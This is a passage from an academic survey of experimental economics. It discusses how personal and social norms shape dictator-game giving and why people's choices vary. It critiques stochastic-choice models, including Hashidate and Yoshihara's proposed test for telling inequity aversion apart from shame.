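Economists usually estimate how much a person cares about norms from how much she gives, and then use the estimate to explain her giving. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov avoided this circularity in 2016 with a task that involves no sharing. Participants guide a figure past a series of red traffic lights. The stated rule is to wait for green, but participants lose money every second and face no penalty for walking through on red. Nobody else gains if they wait, so neither goodwill nor dislike of inequality gives them a reason to.

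Capraro and Perc (2021) report in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* that people who follow the rule to wait at the lights also give more in dictator games. Carpenter and Robbett add that groups made up of rule-followers are better at sustaining cooperation. Some people may simply be more willing to obey norms, which would explain why they both wait and share.

Other explanations are possible, however. Someone who doesn't care much about small sums will mind both waiting and giving less. A participant who wants to please the experimenter may also do both. The task rules out concern for a recipient as the reason for waiting, but it doesn't prove that a norm is the reason for giving.

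### Whose norm do people follow?

Krupka and Weber measured what people expect others to approve of, but a dictator alone at a computer may care more about her own standard. Capraro and Perc favour this view. They cite an experiment by Arthur Schram and Gary Charness in which advice from other people about what dictators ought to do increased giving only when the choices were public. They also cite work by Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo in which describing the dictator's options in morally loaded words changed how much people gave. Changes in what people personally considered right could explain this effect.

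Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, measured social and personal norms in the same people. Participants rated the actions in four games twice, once by society's opinion and once by their own. They earned money for matching others' ratings of the social norm, but not for their personal ratings, which had no correct answer. About four weeks later, 250 of them played the games in a laboratory in Cologne. They had not known they would play the games they had rated.

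In the dictator game, ratings of social and personal norms were strongly correlated (0.72), but a person's two ratings of the same action differed about half the time. Both ratings predicted behaviour. When choices were private, the estimated weights were 0.727 for each euro, 0.734 for the social norm and 1.399 for the personal norm. By these estimates, people would give up about €3.85 to choose an action with the best personal rating instead of the worst, but only about €2 for the same change in social rating.

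Half the participants knew before playing that they would have to stand up afterwards, say their first name and read out their choices to everyone in the room. In the dictator game, this raised the value of having the best social rating rather than the worst from about €2 to more than €5. The weight on the personal norm hardly changed, as one would expect if an audience adds shame but not guilt.

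An audience also increased the weight participants put on the social norm in a dictator game with a tax on gifts, but not in the ultimatum game or in a game where a third person could punish the dictator. The dictator results contrast with those of the 20-country experiment, where the audience saw only pseudonyms.

Bašić and Verrina found that money and the social norm still mattered to people's choices after accounting for personal ratings, and that people often chose actions they had not rated highest. Participants could apparently distinguish what they thought right from what they preferred overall, so personal ratings probably do not predict behaviour merely because they describe what people want to do.

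### Norms against stated principles

Hargreaves Heap, Matakos and Weber (2022), in *Non-selfish behavior*, compared norms directly with preferences. They told 2,408 people in Britain, the United States and western Europe about a group whose members earn money by taking a quiz. Average incomes ranged from £20 in the bottom fifth to £110 in the top fifth. Participants first chose the principle of justice they thought should govern the group's incomes, and later chose one of four distributions, each designed to fit one of the principles. They also guessed which distribution most participants would choose, and earned 50p if right.

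The table shows how often people chose the distribution that matched their principle and how often they chose the one they thought was most popular.

| Principle | Incomes from bottom fifth to top fifth | Chosen by those who held the principle | Chosen by those who thought it most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise inequality | £30, £60, £60, £60, £60 | 19% | 47% |
| Allow inequality only if it helps the worst-off | £40, £40, £50, £60, £80 | 69% | 77% |
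| Reward ability and talent | £20, £30, £40, £70, £110 | 17% | 35% |
| Maximise average income | £20, £30, £50, £70, £110 | 16% | 53% |

About 38% of participants wanted to reward ability and talent, and only 14% chose the principle of helping the worst-off. Yet half chose the distribution that was best for the worst-off, and 49% thought it would be the most popular. The results were similar whether participants were outside the group or belonged to it and had their own pay at stake. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues conclude that people follow norms more than preferences, especially when they are unsure of their principles. In a follow-up experiment, people who were more confident in their principle were more likely to act on it.

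This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers asked what most people would choose, not what most would approve of. People also tend to assume that others are like themselves, so a participant who liked a distribution may have guessed that it was popular. Results were similar when participants guessed before choosing, but they could still have based their guesses on their own preferences.

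The measure of preferences is weak too. When the researchers asked 200 other people to pick the distribution that matched their principle, only 45% got it right, so many participants who seemed to abandon their principle may have misapplied it. But most of the mistakes that favoured the worst-off came from people who wanted to minimise inequality, and the perceived norm remained the better predictor even when the researchers left out everyone with that principle. A person can also believe in rewarding talent and still feel sorry for someone left with £20, so her abstract principle can be a poor guide to how much she cares about other people's payoffs. And since the choice involved five income groups, it may be weak evidence of how people treat a single recipient.

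Carpenter and Robbett tested more directly whether norms alone could explain dictators' choices. If everyone only wanted to do what is appropriate, but people disagreed about what that is, an economist might mistake their disagreements for different degrees of altruism. Carpenter and Robbett simulated this by assuming that each of their raters always chose the option she had rated more appropriate. The simulated choices produced very different estimates from the real dictators' choices, so people seem to care about payoffs as well as norms.

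### Does rating an action change how people behave?

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties gave much the same ratings of how appropriate each choice was. If people adjusted their ratings to excuse what they had done or planned to do, dictators should have been more lenient about keeping the money. The ratings also don't simply describe what people do. In Krupka and Weber's standard game, 83% of raters called the equal split very appropriate, but few dictators chose it.

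Conversely, asking people about a norm can make them follow it. Capraro and Perc describe an experiment in which people who first stated what they thought was morally right gave considerably more in a dictator game, and the effect carried over into a later prisoner's dilemma. This is good evidence that personal norms influence giving, since merely bringing them to mind changed behaviour. But researchers who ask about norms just before a game may also find more generosity, and a closer match between norms and choices, than they would have found without asking.

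Krupka and Weber avoided this by using different people for the ratings and the games, so they could not compare a dictator's choice with her own view of the norm. Bašić and Verrina could make that comparison, and relied on the four-week gap to make people forget their ratings. Their results held when they looked only at participants who said they didn't fully remember the earlier questions.

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues asked participants about principles and distributions within a few minutes of each other. Stating a principle first should have encouraged participants to follow it, so it cannot explain why so many did not. But before choosing a distribution, participants also had to guess which principle most others would choose, which may have made them think more about the majority.

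## Why does the same person choose differently from the same menu?

The models of selfishness, inequity aversion and shame all give a person one best choice from each menu, apart from ties, but real people are less consistent. In a short experiment for *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked 57 students in California to choose between two ways of paying three people. One gave everyone $13, and the other gave the chooser $17, a second person $27 and a third $1. The students knew they would answer three times in a row, and 42% changed their answer at least once.

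Suppose 60% of dictators choose (10,0) from {(10,0),(5,5)}. This could be because 60% of people always keep the money and the rest always share, or because everyone keeps it 60% of the time. With one choice per person, the two cases look the same. If each person chooses twice, nobody switches in the first case, but 48% do in the second, provided their two choices are independent. People do differ, since the types that Bruhin and colleagues found were stable over three months, but differences between people can't explain why one student gives two different answers within a minute.

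A person's choices may vary unintentionally because she misjudges the options or her mood changes. Or she may randomise deliberately because she would rather face a lottery over the options than commit to one.

### Three times in a row

In their main experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva used choices between lotteries to try to separate these explanations. In the first part, 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered ten questions several times each. The repetitions were far apart, and the students did not know that questions would repeat. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, this time knowing about the repetition. The researchers paid each student for one randomly drawn decision from the two parts, so nobody could spread risk by collecting prizes from several lotteries.

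When the repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of students varied their answer to at least one question, and 71% still did when the repetitions came in a row. If the variation were unintended, it should have mostly disappeared when the repetitions came in a row, because moods and attention can change over half an hour but hardly between two identical questions a few seconds apart.

Nearly all the variation came from questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In one, students chose between an even chance of $0.50 or $4.50 and a safer lottery that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. 45% of them varied their answers, whether the repetitions were far apart or in a row. When one lottery was clearly better, no more than 6% did. Boredom alone would have produced variation on those questions too, although changing answers there would have cost the students more.

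The students also don't seem to have reconsidered a question when it was repeated. They took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each consecutive repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. In the first part they could sometimes pay 5 cents to let a simulated coin toss decide, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who preferred one lottery, even momentarily, would have no reason to pay for that.

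Afterwards, 79% of those who had given different answers to the same question repeated in a row said they had done it on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify, and 12% said they had changed their minds. People may invent such reasons later, but the coin tosses also suggest that the variation was deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't exclude a model in which tastes change at random even between consecutive questions.

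Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment with 109 students in Rome and a new set of lotteries. When repetitions came in a row rather than far apart, the rate of switching fell from 38.4% to 27.1% on hard questions and from 34.3% to 20.4% on easy ones. They attribute the switching that disappeared to noise and most of the rest to intention. The high rate on easy questions is surprising, although in one of the three easy pairs both lotteries had the same expected value. Manghi and colleagues also found that switching depended on conspicuous features of the lotteries, such as the chance of winning nothing. If people's attention drifts from one feature to another, some of the remaining switching may also be unintended.

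### Random utility

A stochastic choice function gives the probability P(x|A) that a person chooses allocation x from menu A. For each menu, the probabilities add up to one. Economists usually explain them with random utility. In these models, a person's utilities vary from one occasion to the next, and each time she picks whatever has the highest utility at that moment. If u(x) is the stable part of her utility and e(x) is a random shock, then

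P(x|A) = the probability that u(x) + e(x) is the highest such sum in A.

When the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logit model:

P(x|A) = exp(ηu(x)) / [the sum of exp(ηu(y)) over all y in A].

The number η measures how strongly utility affects a person's choice. If η is zero, she is equally likely to choose any allocation on the menu, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the one with the highest utility.

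Suppose a dictator with Fehr-Schmidt utility hardly minds being ahead (b = 0.1) and minds being behind more (a = 0.5). She values (10,0) at 10 − 1 = 9, (5,5) at 5, and (0,10) at −5. Her choices with η = 0.2 are as follows.

| Menu | (10,0) | (5,5) | (0,10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(10,0),(5,5)} | 69% | 31% | – |
| {(10,0),(5,5),(0,10)} | 66% | 30% | 4% |

In the logit model, adding the third allocation reduces the probabilities of the other two by the same proportion, so (10,0) remains 2.2 times as likely as (5,5). Other random utility models need not keep this ratio constant, but in none of them can adding an option make an old one more likely. Whenever (5,5) has the highest utility of the three allocations, it also has higher utility than (10,0), so she would have picked it from the shorter menu too.

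This property, called Regularity, means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. The argument holds for any distribution of the shocks, independent or not, as long as the utilities themselves don't depend on the menu. It also applies to a sample of different people, each with fixed preferences, if the same mix of people faces both menus.

Regularity says only that adding an option to a menu cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen. List's finding that fewer dictators gave once they could also take a dollar does not by itself violate this, because the new option may have attracted some of them. With only three possible allocations, Regularity is also a complete test of random utility, because some random utility model can reproduce any choice probabilities that satisfy it.

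### Mistaking noise for generosity

The dictator in the table has a b of 0.1, far below the 0.5 she would need to prefer an equal split, yet she shares 31% of the time. If 100 people exactly like her each chose once, a researcher who ignored noise would classify about 31 of them as inequity-averse and 69 as selfish.

Random errors raise a selfish person's average gift in a dictator game, because someone who wants to give nothing can only err by giving too much. If she keeps all $10 four times in five and otherwise picks a whole-dollar gift from $0 to $10 at random, her average gift is $1. The same problem arises in public goods games, where players decide how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, estimated each player's decision rule and attributed the apparent excess generosity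 to random variation and a few altruists.

Adding a noise term to the model helps, but researchers have to decide where the noise enters. Conte and Moffatt (2010), in *The Econometric Modelling of Social Preferences*, compared the possibilities using the experiment in which Cappelen and colleagues had people produce money before dividing it. In that study's model, a person who divides a total of X and considers m her fair share gets utility from keeping y of

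V = γy − β(y − m)²/(2X),

where γ is the weight on money and β the weight on fairness. Her best choice is y = m + (γ/β)X. If X is 1,000 kroner, m is 500 and γ/β is 0.2, she keeps 700.

Someone who keeps 750 may have misjudged how much she would like that division (random utility). She may have aimed for 700 and missed, which Conte and Moffatt call random behaviour. Or she may have cared less about fairness that day (random preference). Each explanation implies something different about how selfish she is.

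The data also had two sharp peaks, with people keeping exactly half in 27% of the 190 decisions and everything in 31%. An error that varies smoothly around a person's best amount would almost never produce exactly half. Conte and Moffatt therefore allow that some people may follow their fairness ideal exactly, and treat keeping everything as an upper limit that stops selfish people from taking more. At least two of their five models captured the main features of the data. Random preference alone cannot explain why someone keeps less than every fairness ideal would give her, because in the model wanting money can only raise the amount she keeps.

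Conte and Moffatt consider random utility unsuitable here, because people could name any amount rather than pick from a short list. But Breitmoser (2013), in *Estimation of social preferences in generalized dictator games*, analysed two large sets of dictator-game data and found that random utility models identified types of people robustly, while models of random behaviour and random tastes did not. So the number of altruists a study finds may depend partly on how researchers model errors.

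Noise can also shift a person's average choice. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) develops a model in which people rely more on their prior expectations when they have only a vague sense of the amounts or of their own concern for others. Two people who care equally about a recipient could then give different amounts on average because one finds the decision harder.

### Choosing the probabilities

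In random utility models, a person picks an allocation and the probabilities follow from her changing tastes. In a perturbed-utility model, she picks the probabilities themselves. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a person who chooses them to maximise

the sum over all x in A of [u(x)p(x) − c(p(x))],

where p(x) is the probability of choosing x and the probabilities must add up to one. The cost c is strictly convex, so each extra bit of probability on the same allocation costs more than the last.

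The cost may represent the effort of avoiding mistakes, or reluctance to commit when the person is unsure which option is better. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, so we can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether someone randomises on purpose.

Suppose the cost is c(p) = 5p² and the dictator has the same utilities as before, 9 for (10,0) and 5 for (5,5). If she always chooses (10,0), she gets a utility of 9 minus a cost of 5, which is 4. If she chooses it 70% of the time and shares otherwise, her expected utility drops to 7.8, but the cost drops to 5(0.49 + 0.09) = 2.9, which leaves her with 4.9.

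To see why 70% is best, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one allocation to another. She gains the difference in utility and pays the difference in marginal cost, c′. At the best mixture no such move helps, so u(x) − c′(p(x)) must be the same for every allocation she sometimes chooses. Economists write this first-order condition as

u(x) + λ = c′(p(x)),

where λ is a number that depends on the menu and makes the probabilities add up to one. Here c′(p) is 10p. For (10,0) the difference is 9 − 7 = 2, and for (5,5) it is 5 − 3 = 2, so λ is −2.

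The condition also shows why a convex cost spreads choices out. If she committed to (10,0), moving 1% of probability to (5,5) would lose her 0.04 in utility but save about 0.10 in cost. She would commit only if the utility gap were at least 10. She never chooses (0,10), because its utility of −5 is too low for her to give it any probability. Every allocation gets some chance only if the slope of the cost falls without limit as p approaches zero. The cost (1/η)p ln p has this property, and putting it into the first-order condition gives exactly the logit model. Logit therefore belongs to both families, although neither family contains the other.

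If the menu also includes (8,2), which is worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4 to her, she chooses it 36% of the time, and the probabilities of (10,0) and (5,5) fall to 52% and 12%. They fall because λ drops from −2 to −3.8. Whenever a new option is chosen with positive probability, the old options' probabilities must sum to less than before, so λ must fall. The old options' utilities and the cost function haven't changed, so none of those options can become more likely. A person who randomises deliberately in this way still satisfies Regularity.

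### When the cost changes

In an earlier draft of their paper, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2014) also let the cost function differ between allocations or between menus. The table shows what each version of the model permits when someone adds an option to a menu.

| The cost function is | Can an old option become more likely? | Can two old options swap ranks? |
|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | No | No |
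| Different for each allocation | No | Yes |
| Different for each menu | Yes | No |
| Different for each allocation in each menu | Yes | Yes |

If the cost depends on the allocation, the fall in λ still lowers the probability of every original allocation, but it lowers some more than others. The dictator might usually choose (10,0) over (5,5) when those are the only options, yet choose (5,5) more often than (10,0) once a third is added. Regularity still holds because both probabilities have fallen, although that of (5,5) has fallen less.

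Regularity can fail if the cost depends on the menu. In the logit example, suppose that adding (0,10) makes it harder to concentrate on the best option, so that η falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The dictator now chooses (10,0) 52% of the time, (5,5) 35% and (0,10) 13%. She likes the equal split no better than before, but she chooses it more often, up from 31%, because the lower η makes her choices more even.

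A researcher who can pick a new cost for every menu can account for many violations after seeing them, but can't predict which added options will cause one. If the cost can also vary between allocations within a menu, the model fits any data and so explains nothing. One way to restrict the cost is to tie it to a norm.

### Options that are better together

In *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018), a person has preferences over lotteries and chooses her favorite of all the mixtures she could make from the menu. There is no separate penalty for committing. If she strictly prefers some mixture to each of its parts, she must violate Regularity somewhere.

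For example, suppose lotteries q and r are each worth $8 to her, but an even chance of playing one or the other is worth $10, because each makes up for the other's weakness. A third lottery, s, is almost identical to that mixture but slightly worse, at $9.90. From {q,s} she nearly always picks s. If the experimenter adds r, she can make the better mixture herself by picking q half the time and r the other half, so adding r makes her much more likely to pick q.

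In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the person also benefits from spreading her choices, but the benefit depends only on how much probability each option gets, not on how well the options complement each other. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the two models agree only when someone randomises out of indifference. Their own model is also limited in that, apart from ties, adding an option she never chooses can't change what she does, because it doesn't improve her best mixture.

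Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment can't distinguish between these models, because its questions offered only two lotteries at a time and Regularity concerns what happens when a menu grows. Hashidate and Yoshihara (2026), in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, cite a giving experiment with four menus in which 42% of participants violated Regularity, and conclude that random utility is too strict for those participants and the hedging model too strict for the rest. The case against random utility is stronger, because a single genuine violation contradicts it. The hedging model implies a violation somewhere among all possible menus, so someone who shows none in four menus may still show one in a fifth.

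## Can one added allocation separate inequity aversion from shame?

In *Stochastic Choice and Social Preference*, Hashidate and Yoshihara (2019) began with a different perturbed-utility model for each motive. The penalty for randomising varied with the menu for an inequity-averse dictator and with the allocation for a shame-averse one. Only the menu-dependent penalty allows violations of Regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, so Hashidate and Yoshihara used such violations to discuss how the motives differ. They still had two models in *Stochastic Choice and Social Preferences* (2021).

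By 2023 they had merged the two into a single model that always satisfies Regularity. They therefore needed another way to detect the difference, and proposed checking which of the two original allocations a dictator chooses more often after a third is added.

### Selfish utility and a norm in the cost

In the 2023 model, the dictator picks the probabilities p(x) that maximise

the sum over all x in A of [u(x1)p(x) − c(p(x); φ(x))].

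Her utility u depends only on her own payoff. Her norm affects the cost c through φ(x), the norm value of each allocation x she might choose. At any given probability, the marginal cost must be lower for an allocation with a higher norm value. So if she considers (5,5) fairer than (10,0), raising the probability of (10,0) from 80% to 81% adds more to her cost than the same increase would for (5,5).

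Hashidate and Yoshihara interpret the cost as psychological. A dictator who would be ashamed to take the selfish option every time may take it only some of the time. Under the model, if she always picks the same allocation from a menu, it must be the one that pays her most. The model therefore rules out a dictator who shares equally every time at a cost to herself.

The norm can favour equality, generosity or even selfishness, as long as it ranks a larger equal split above a smaller one. A norm based only on the payoff gap doesn't quite meet this requirement, because it ranks (4,4) and (5,5) equally, but they use one anyway to represent inequity aversion.

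### The proposed test

The experimenter starts with the menu {(4,4),(5,2)}, from which the dictator chooses (4,4) more often, and then adds (6,1). Hashidate and Yoshihara argue that (6,1) does not affect how an inequity-averse dictator compares the other two, since (4,4) is still fairer than (5,2). She should still choose (4,4) more often. For a shame-averse dictator, (5,2) is now a compromise between the fairest and the most selfish option, so she may choose it more often than (4,4).

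They illustrate the argument with three examples in which u(x1) = x1. The cost is 2^(x1/100)·p ln p under the selfish norm and 2^d·p² under the inequity norm, where d is the payoff gap. The shame norm is the product φ = (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) from Dillenberger and Sadowski, and its cost is 2^(100/φ)·p ln p. The table shows the resulting choice probabilities.

| Norm | (4,4) from the pair | (5,2) from the pair | (4,4) from all three | (5,2) from all three | (6,1) from all three |
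|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27.5% | 72.5% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 65.5% |
| Inequity-averse | 83.3% | 16.7% | 78.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% |
| Shame | 56.5% | 43.5% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 36.3% |

(The draft misprints the 43.5% as 43.79%.) With the shame norm, (5,2) overtakes (4,4), and with the inequity norm it doesn't.

The dictator with the selfish norm already prefers (5,2) in the pair, so the test excludes her. Her norm also barely changes her choice probabilities. Without it, the model would be an ordinary logit with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67% for the three options. The norm's small effect comes from a multiplier that is larger for more selfish allocations, although this norm is supposed to favour them.

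### Swapping the costs

The inequity and shame examples differ in both the norm's multiplier and the cost. The inequity example has a quadratic cost, p², and the shame example has an entropy cost, p ln p. To see which difference matters, we can keep each norm's multiplier and swap the costs.

| Multiplier k | (4,4) | (5,2) | (6,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity norm, 2^d | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Shame norm, 2^(100/φ) | 16 | 47.03 | 141.32 |

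At the best mixture, own payoff minus marginal cost is the same number, μ, for every allocation the dictator sometimes picks. The marginal cost is 2kp for the quadratic cost and k(ln p + 1) for the entropy cost. Solving for the probabilities gives

p = (x1 − μ)/(2k) with the quadratic cost,

p = exp((x1 − μ)/k − 1) with the entropy cost,

where μ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take the shame norm with the quadratic cost. If p is the probability of (4,4) in the pair, then

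4 − 32p = 5 − 94.06(1 − p),

so p = 93.06/126.06 = 0.738. With all three options,

(4 − μ)/32 + (5 − μ)/94.06 + (6 − μ)/282.65 = 1,

which gives μ = −17.63. The three terms are then 0.676, 0.241 and 0.084.

For the inequity norm with the entropy cost, the condition for the pair is

4 − (ln p + 1) = 5 − 8(ln(1 − p) + 1).

Both sides equal about 3.58 when p = 0.561. With all three options,

exp(3 − μ) + exp((5 − μ)/8 − 1) + exp((6 − μ)/32 − 1) = 1,

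which gives μ = 4.50 and the probabilities in the table below. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Norm and swapped cost | (4,4) from the pair | (5,2) from the pair | (4,4) from all three | (5,2) from all three | (6,1) from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity norm, entropy cost | 56.1% | 43.9% | 22.3% | 39.2% | 38.6% |
| Shame norm, quadratic cost | 73.8% | 26.2% | 67.6% | 24.1% | 8.4% |

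The results are now swapped, with (5,2) overtaking (4,4) under the inequity norm but not under the shame norm. In these examples, whether the reversal occurs depends on the cost function, not the norm.

### Why the entropy cost reverses the order

The function p ln p is lowest when p is 1/e, or about 37%. A large multiplier therefore pulls an allocation's probability towards 37%, and the least acceptable allocations have the largest multipliers. With two options, the probabilities average 50%, so (5,2) ends up closer to 37% and (4,4) gets the rest. With three options, the average is only 33%, but the two less acceptable allocations are still pulled towards 37%, which leaves less than a third for (4,4).

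This also violates the model's requirement that a less acceptable allocation have a higher marginal cost at every probability. The marginal cost k(ln p + 1) is negative when p is below 1/e, so a larger multiplier k makes it lower. In the published shame example, all three probabilities are below 1/e once (6,1) is on the menu, so at each of them a less acceptable allocation has a lower marginal cost.

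The problem is easier to see with more extreme menus. Hashidate and Yoshihara also apply their examples to an experiment by Miao and Zhong, who let dictators set the probability of each of two allocations. One menu was {(10,10),(0,0)}, where (10,10) is better for both people and has the higher norm value. Hashidate and Yoshihara report that the dictator in their shame example puts a probability of 50% on (10,10). Solving the condition gives 63%, which still leaves both people with nothing 37% of the time. In the experiment, only 3% of participants randomised on this menu.

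The inequity example makes an implausible prediction for {(16,4),(0,0)}. The gap of 12 multiplies the cost by 4,096, so the dictator chooses (16,4) only 0.2% of the time and otherwise leaves both people with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt avoid such predictions by keeping b below 1. The failure comes from the strength of the norm in the example, since the quadratic cost satisfies the model's condition.

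### A milder norm is enough

The test can still fail when the cost satisfies the condition. Suppose an inequity-averse dictator has the quadratic cost but a milder norm, with a multiplier of 2^(0.4d) instead of 2^d. The multipliers for the three allocations are then 1, 2.3 and 4. She chooses (4,4) from the pair 54.5% of the time and (5,2) 45.5%. When the experimenter adds (6,1), her ranking of the original two reverses without any shame or entropy: she chooses (4,4) 31.6% of the time, (5,2) 35.5% and (6,1) 32.9%.

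Her preference between (4,4) and (5,2) reverses because the quadratic cost makes the norm matter less for options she seldom picks. Choosing (5,2) instead of (4,4) always gives her 1 more unit of money, but the difference in marginal cost shrinks as both probabilities fall. Once she picks (6,1) a third of the time, the extra money outweighs the norm. Weakening the shame norm by replacing the 100 in its exponent with 35 has the same effect. The share of (4,4) goes from 52% to 32%, and the share of (5,2) from 48% to 35%.

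Other costs never produce a reversal. If a less acceptable allocation adds a fixed amount per unit of probability to an ordinary entropy cost, the model becomes logit with that amount subtracted from the allocation's utility. The ratio of the probabilities of choosing (4,4) and (5,2) then stays the same under either norm, whatever allocation the experimenter adds.

Both norms rank the three allocations in the same order. The payoff gaps are 0, 3 and 5, and the payoff products are 25, 18 and 14. Whatever costs a researcher assigns to the gaps, she could assign the same costs to the products and get identical probabilities. So unless she already knows the cost function, she cannot tell from behavior on these two menus which norm the dictator has.

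### What would someone who never randomises do?

The usual models without randomness don't support the test either. With a linear Fehr-Schmidt penalty, (4,4) is worth 4, (5,2) is worth 5 − 3b and (6,1) is worth 6 − 5b. A dictator prefers (5,2) to (4,4) only if b is below 1/3, and to (6,1) only if b is above 1/2, so she never picks (5,2) when all three are available.

| Dislike of being ahead | Choice from {(4,4),(5,2)} | Choice from {(4,4),(5,2),(6,1)} |
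|---|---|---|
| b below 1/3 | (5,2) | (6,1) |
| b between 1/3 and 2/5 | (4,4) | (6,1) |
| b above 2/5 | (4,4) | (4,4) |

A squared penalty can make (5,2) the best of the three. If the penalty is d²/12, for example, where d is the difference between the two payoffs, (4,4) is worth 4, (5,2) is worth 4.25 and (6,1) is worth 3.92. But a dictator with this penalty also picks (5,2) when the only options are (4,4) and (5,2), so adding (6,1) doesn't change her choice.

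In Dillenberger and Sadowski's 2012 shame model, shame depends on what the dictator picks and on the fairest allocation available. Under the product norm, the fairest allocation is (4,4) both before and after the experimenter adds (6,1). The addition therefore changes neither her shame at picking (5,2) nor her ranking of (4,4) and (5,2). She might switch to (6,1), but never from (4,4) to (5,2).

In the 2023 model, the disutility of choosing an allocation depends on that allocation's norm value, without comparing it to the fairest alternative. "Shame" there describes only the shape of the norm. Hashidate and Yoshihara add the comparison in their 2026 revision.

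Their intuition that (6,1) makes (5,2) more acceptable fits better with Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory, which ranks allocations by the dissatisfaction they cause. When only (4,4) and (5,2) are available, (4,4) causes dissatisfaction of 1, because the dictator could have had 5, and (5,2) causes 2, because the recipient could have had 4. When (6,1) is added, (4,4) causes 3, because the dictator gets 1 less than in (5,2) and 2 less than in (6,1). (5,2) also causes 3, 1 for the dictator and 2 for the recipient. (6,1) causes 4.

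So (5,2) is now as appropriate as (4,4), and a dictator who also wants money prefers it. If an experiment found that individual dictators switch from (4,4) to (5,2), this would be better evidence for a norm that depends on the menu than for either inequity aversion or the 2012 kind of shame. A liking for middle options would also produce the switch, and Hashidate and Yoshihara note that this pattern is known as the compromise effect.

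### Regularity and the inferred norm

In the published shame example, the probability of (5,2) falls from 43.5% to 34.7%, but (5,2) still overtakes (4,4) because the probability of (4,4) falls further. An increase in the probability of (5,2) after the experimenter adds (6,1) would be a much clearer sign of a compromise, but the 2023 model can't represent it because the model implies Regularity. For the same reason, the model can't represent the participants who violated Regularity in the giving experiment with four menus.

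The model's way of inferring the norm has a more basic flaw. It defines y as normatively better than x if adding y to some menu lowers the probability of x, because a fairer alternative is supposed to make x harder to justify. But adding any option that the dictator sometimes picks must lower the probability of at least one other option, whether or not the added option is fairer.

In the published shame example, adding (6,1) lowers the probability of (4,4) from 56.5% to 29.0%, so by this definition (6,1) is normatively better than (4,4). With the same costs, a dictator choosing from {(5,2),(6,1)} picks (6,1) 42.9% of the time, and adding (4,4) lowers that to 36.3%, so (4,4) is also normatively better than (6,1). But the model's axioms require a consistent ranking, in which two allocations can't each be better than the other.

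Hashidate and Yoshihara acknowledge in the 2023 draft that an added option can lower probabilities merely by making the menu larger. They also acknowledge that they need a restriction to separate this effect from that of the norm, but the draft's axioms don't supply one.

### What data would make the test informative?

An experimenter would first need several choices from each person, or stated probabilities. If each person chooses only once, the group's choices can reverse even when nobody randomises or feels shame. Suppose 100 people have the following fixed preferences.

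| People | Preferences | Choice from the pair | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Linear penalty, b = 0.6 | (4,4) | (4,4) |
| 25 | Linear penalty, b = 0.35 | (4,4) | (6,1) |
| 35 | Squared penalty, d²/12 | (5,2) | (5,2) |
| 10 | Selfish | (5,2) | (6,1) |

When only (4,4) and (5,2) are available, 55 people choose (4,4) and 45 choose (5,2). When (6,1) is added, 30 choose (4,4), 35 choose (5,2) and 35 choose (6,1). More people now choose the compromise, (5,2), than the equal split, although 90 of these 100 people are inequity-averse and the rest are selfish.

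The menus should also include allocations that the two norms rank differently. In {(5,5),(5,8)}, the dictator gets 5 either way, so her selfish utility can't affect the choice. The allocation (5,5) is more acceptable under the inequity norm because the payoffs are equal, while (5,8) is more acceptable under the product norm because its norm value is 54, compared with 36 for (5,5). In the 2023 model, she must choose the more acceptable allocation more than half the time, whichever norm she holds. If she chose both equally often, the less acceptable one would have the higher marginal cost, and she would gain by choosing it less. This holds for any cost function that meets the model's condition.

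Charness and Rabin offered subjects a menu of this kind, with a choice between (400,400) and (400,750). Most chose (400,750), which seems to fit the product norm better than the inequity norm. But classifying individuals would require repeated choices, and a person may favour the recipient's gain out of goodwill rather than shame.

To interpret the original test, researchers would have to measure the cost function separately. They could pair (4,4) with each of (5,2), (6,3) and (7,4), which all have a gap of 3. Under the inequity norm, these alternatives have the same cost function, and only the dictator's own payoff changes. For the product norm, they could pair (4,4) with each of (5,2) and (8,1), which both have a norm value of 18. Pairs that include (6,1) would show how its cost differs. Researchers could then derive a definite prediction from each norm about {(4,4),(5,2),(6,1)} before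 anyone chose from it.

Even that would only identify the shape of the norm. To test whether shame is the motive, experimenters would have to run the same menus both with and without the recipient learning the choices. A reversal that appeared only when the recipient learned them would point to shame. Experimenters could also add (3,5) instead of (6,1), which makes (4,4) the middle option by own payoff and leaves (5,2) as the most selfish. If people just like middle options, this should lead more of them to choose (4,4) over (5,2).

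## What if the most generous option on the menu sets the standard?

In the 2023 model, each allocation's own norm value affected the cost of choosing it, and adding an option could never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Hashidate and Yoshihara changed both features in their revision of November 2026. The cost of randomising now depends on the norm value of the best allocation on the menu. They call this value the normative ceiling. "Best" means best by the dictator's personal norm, so if she thinks it right to give as much as possible, the most generous option sets the ceiling.

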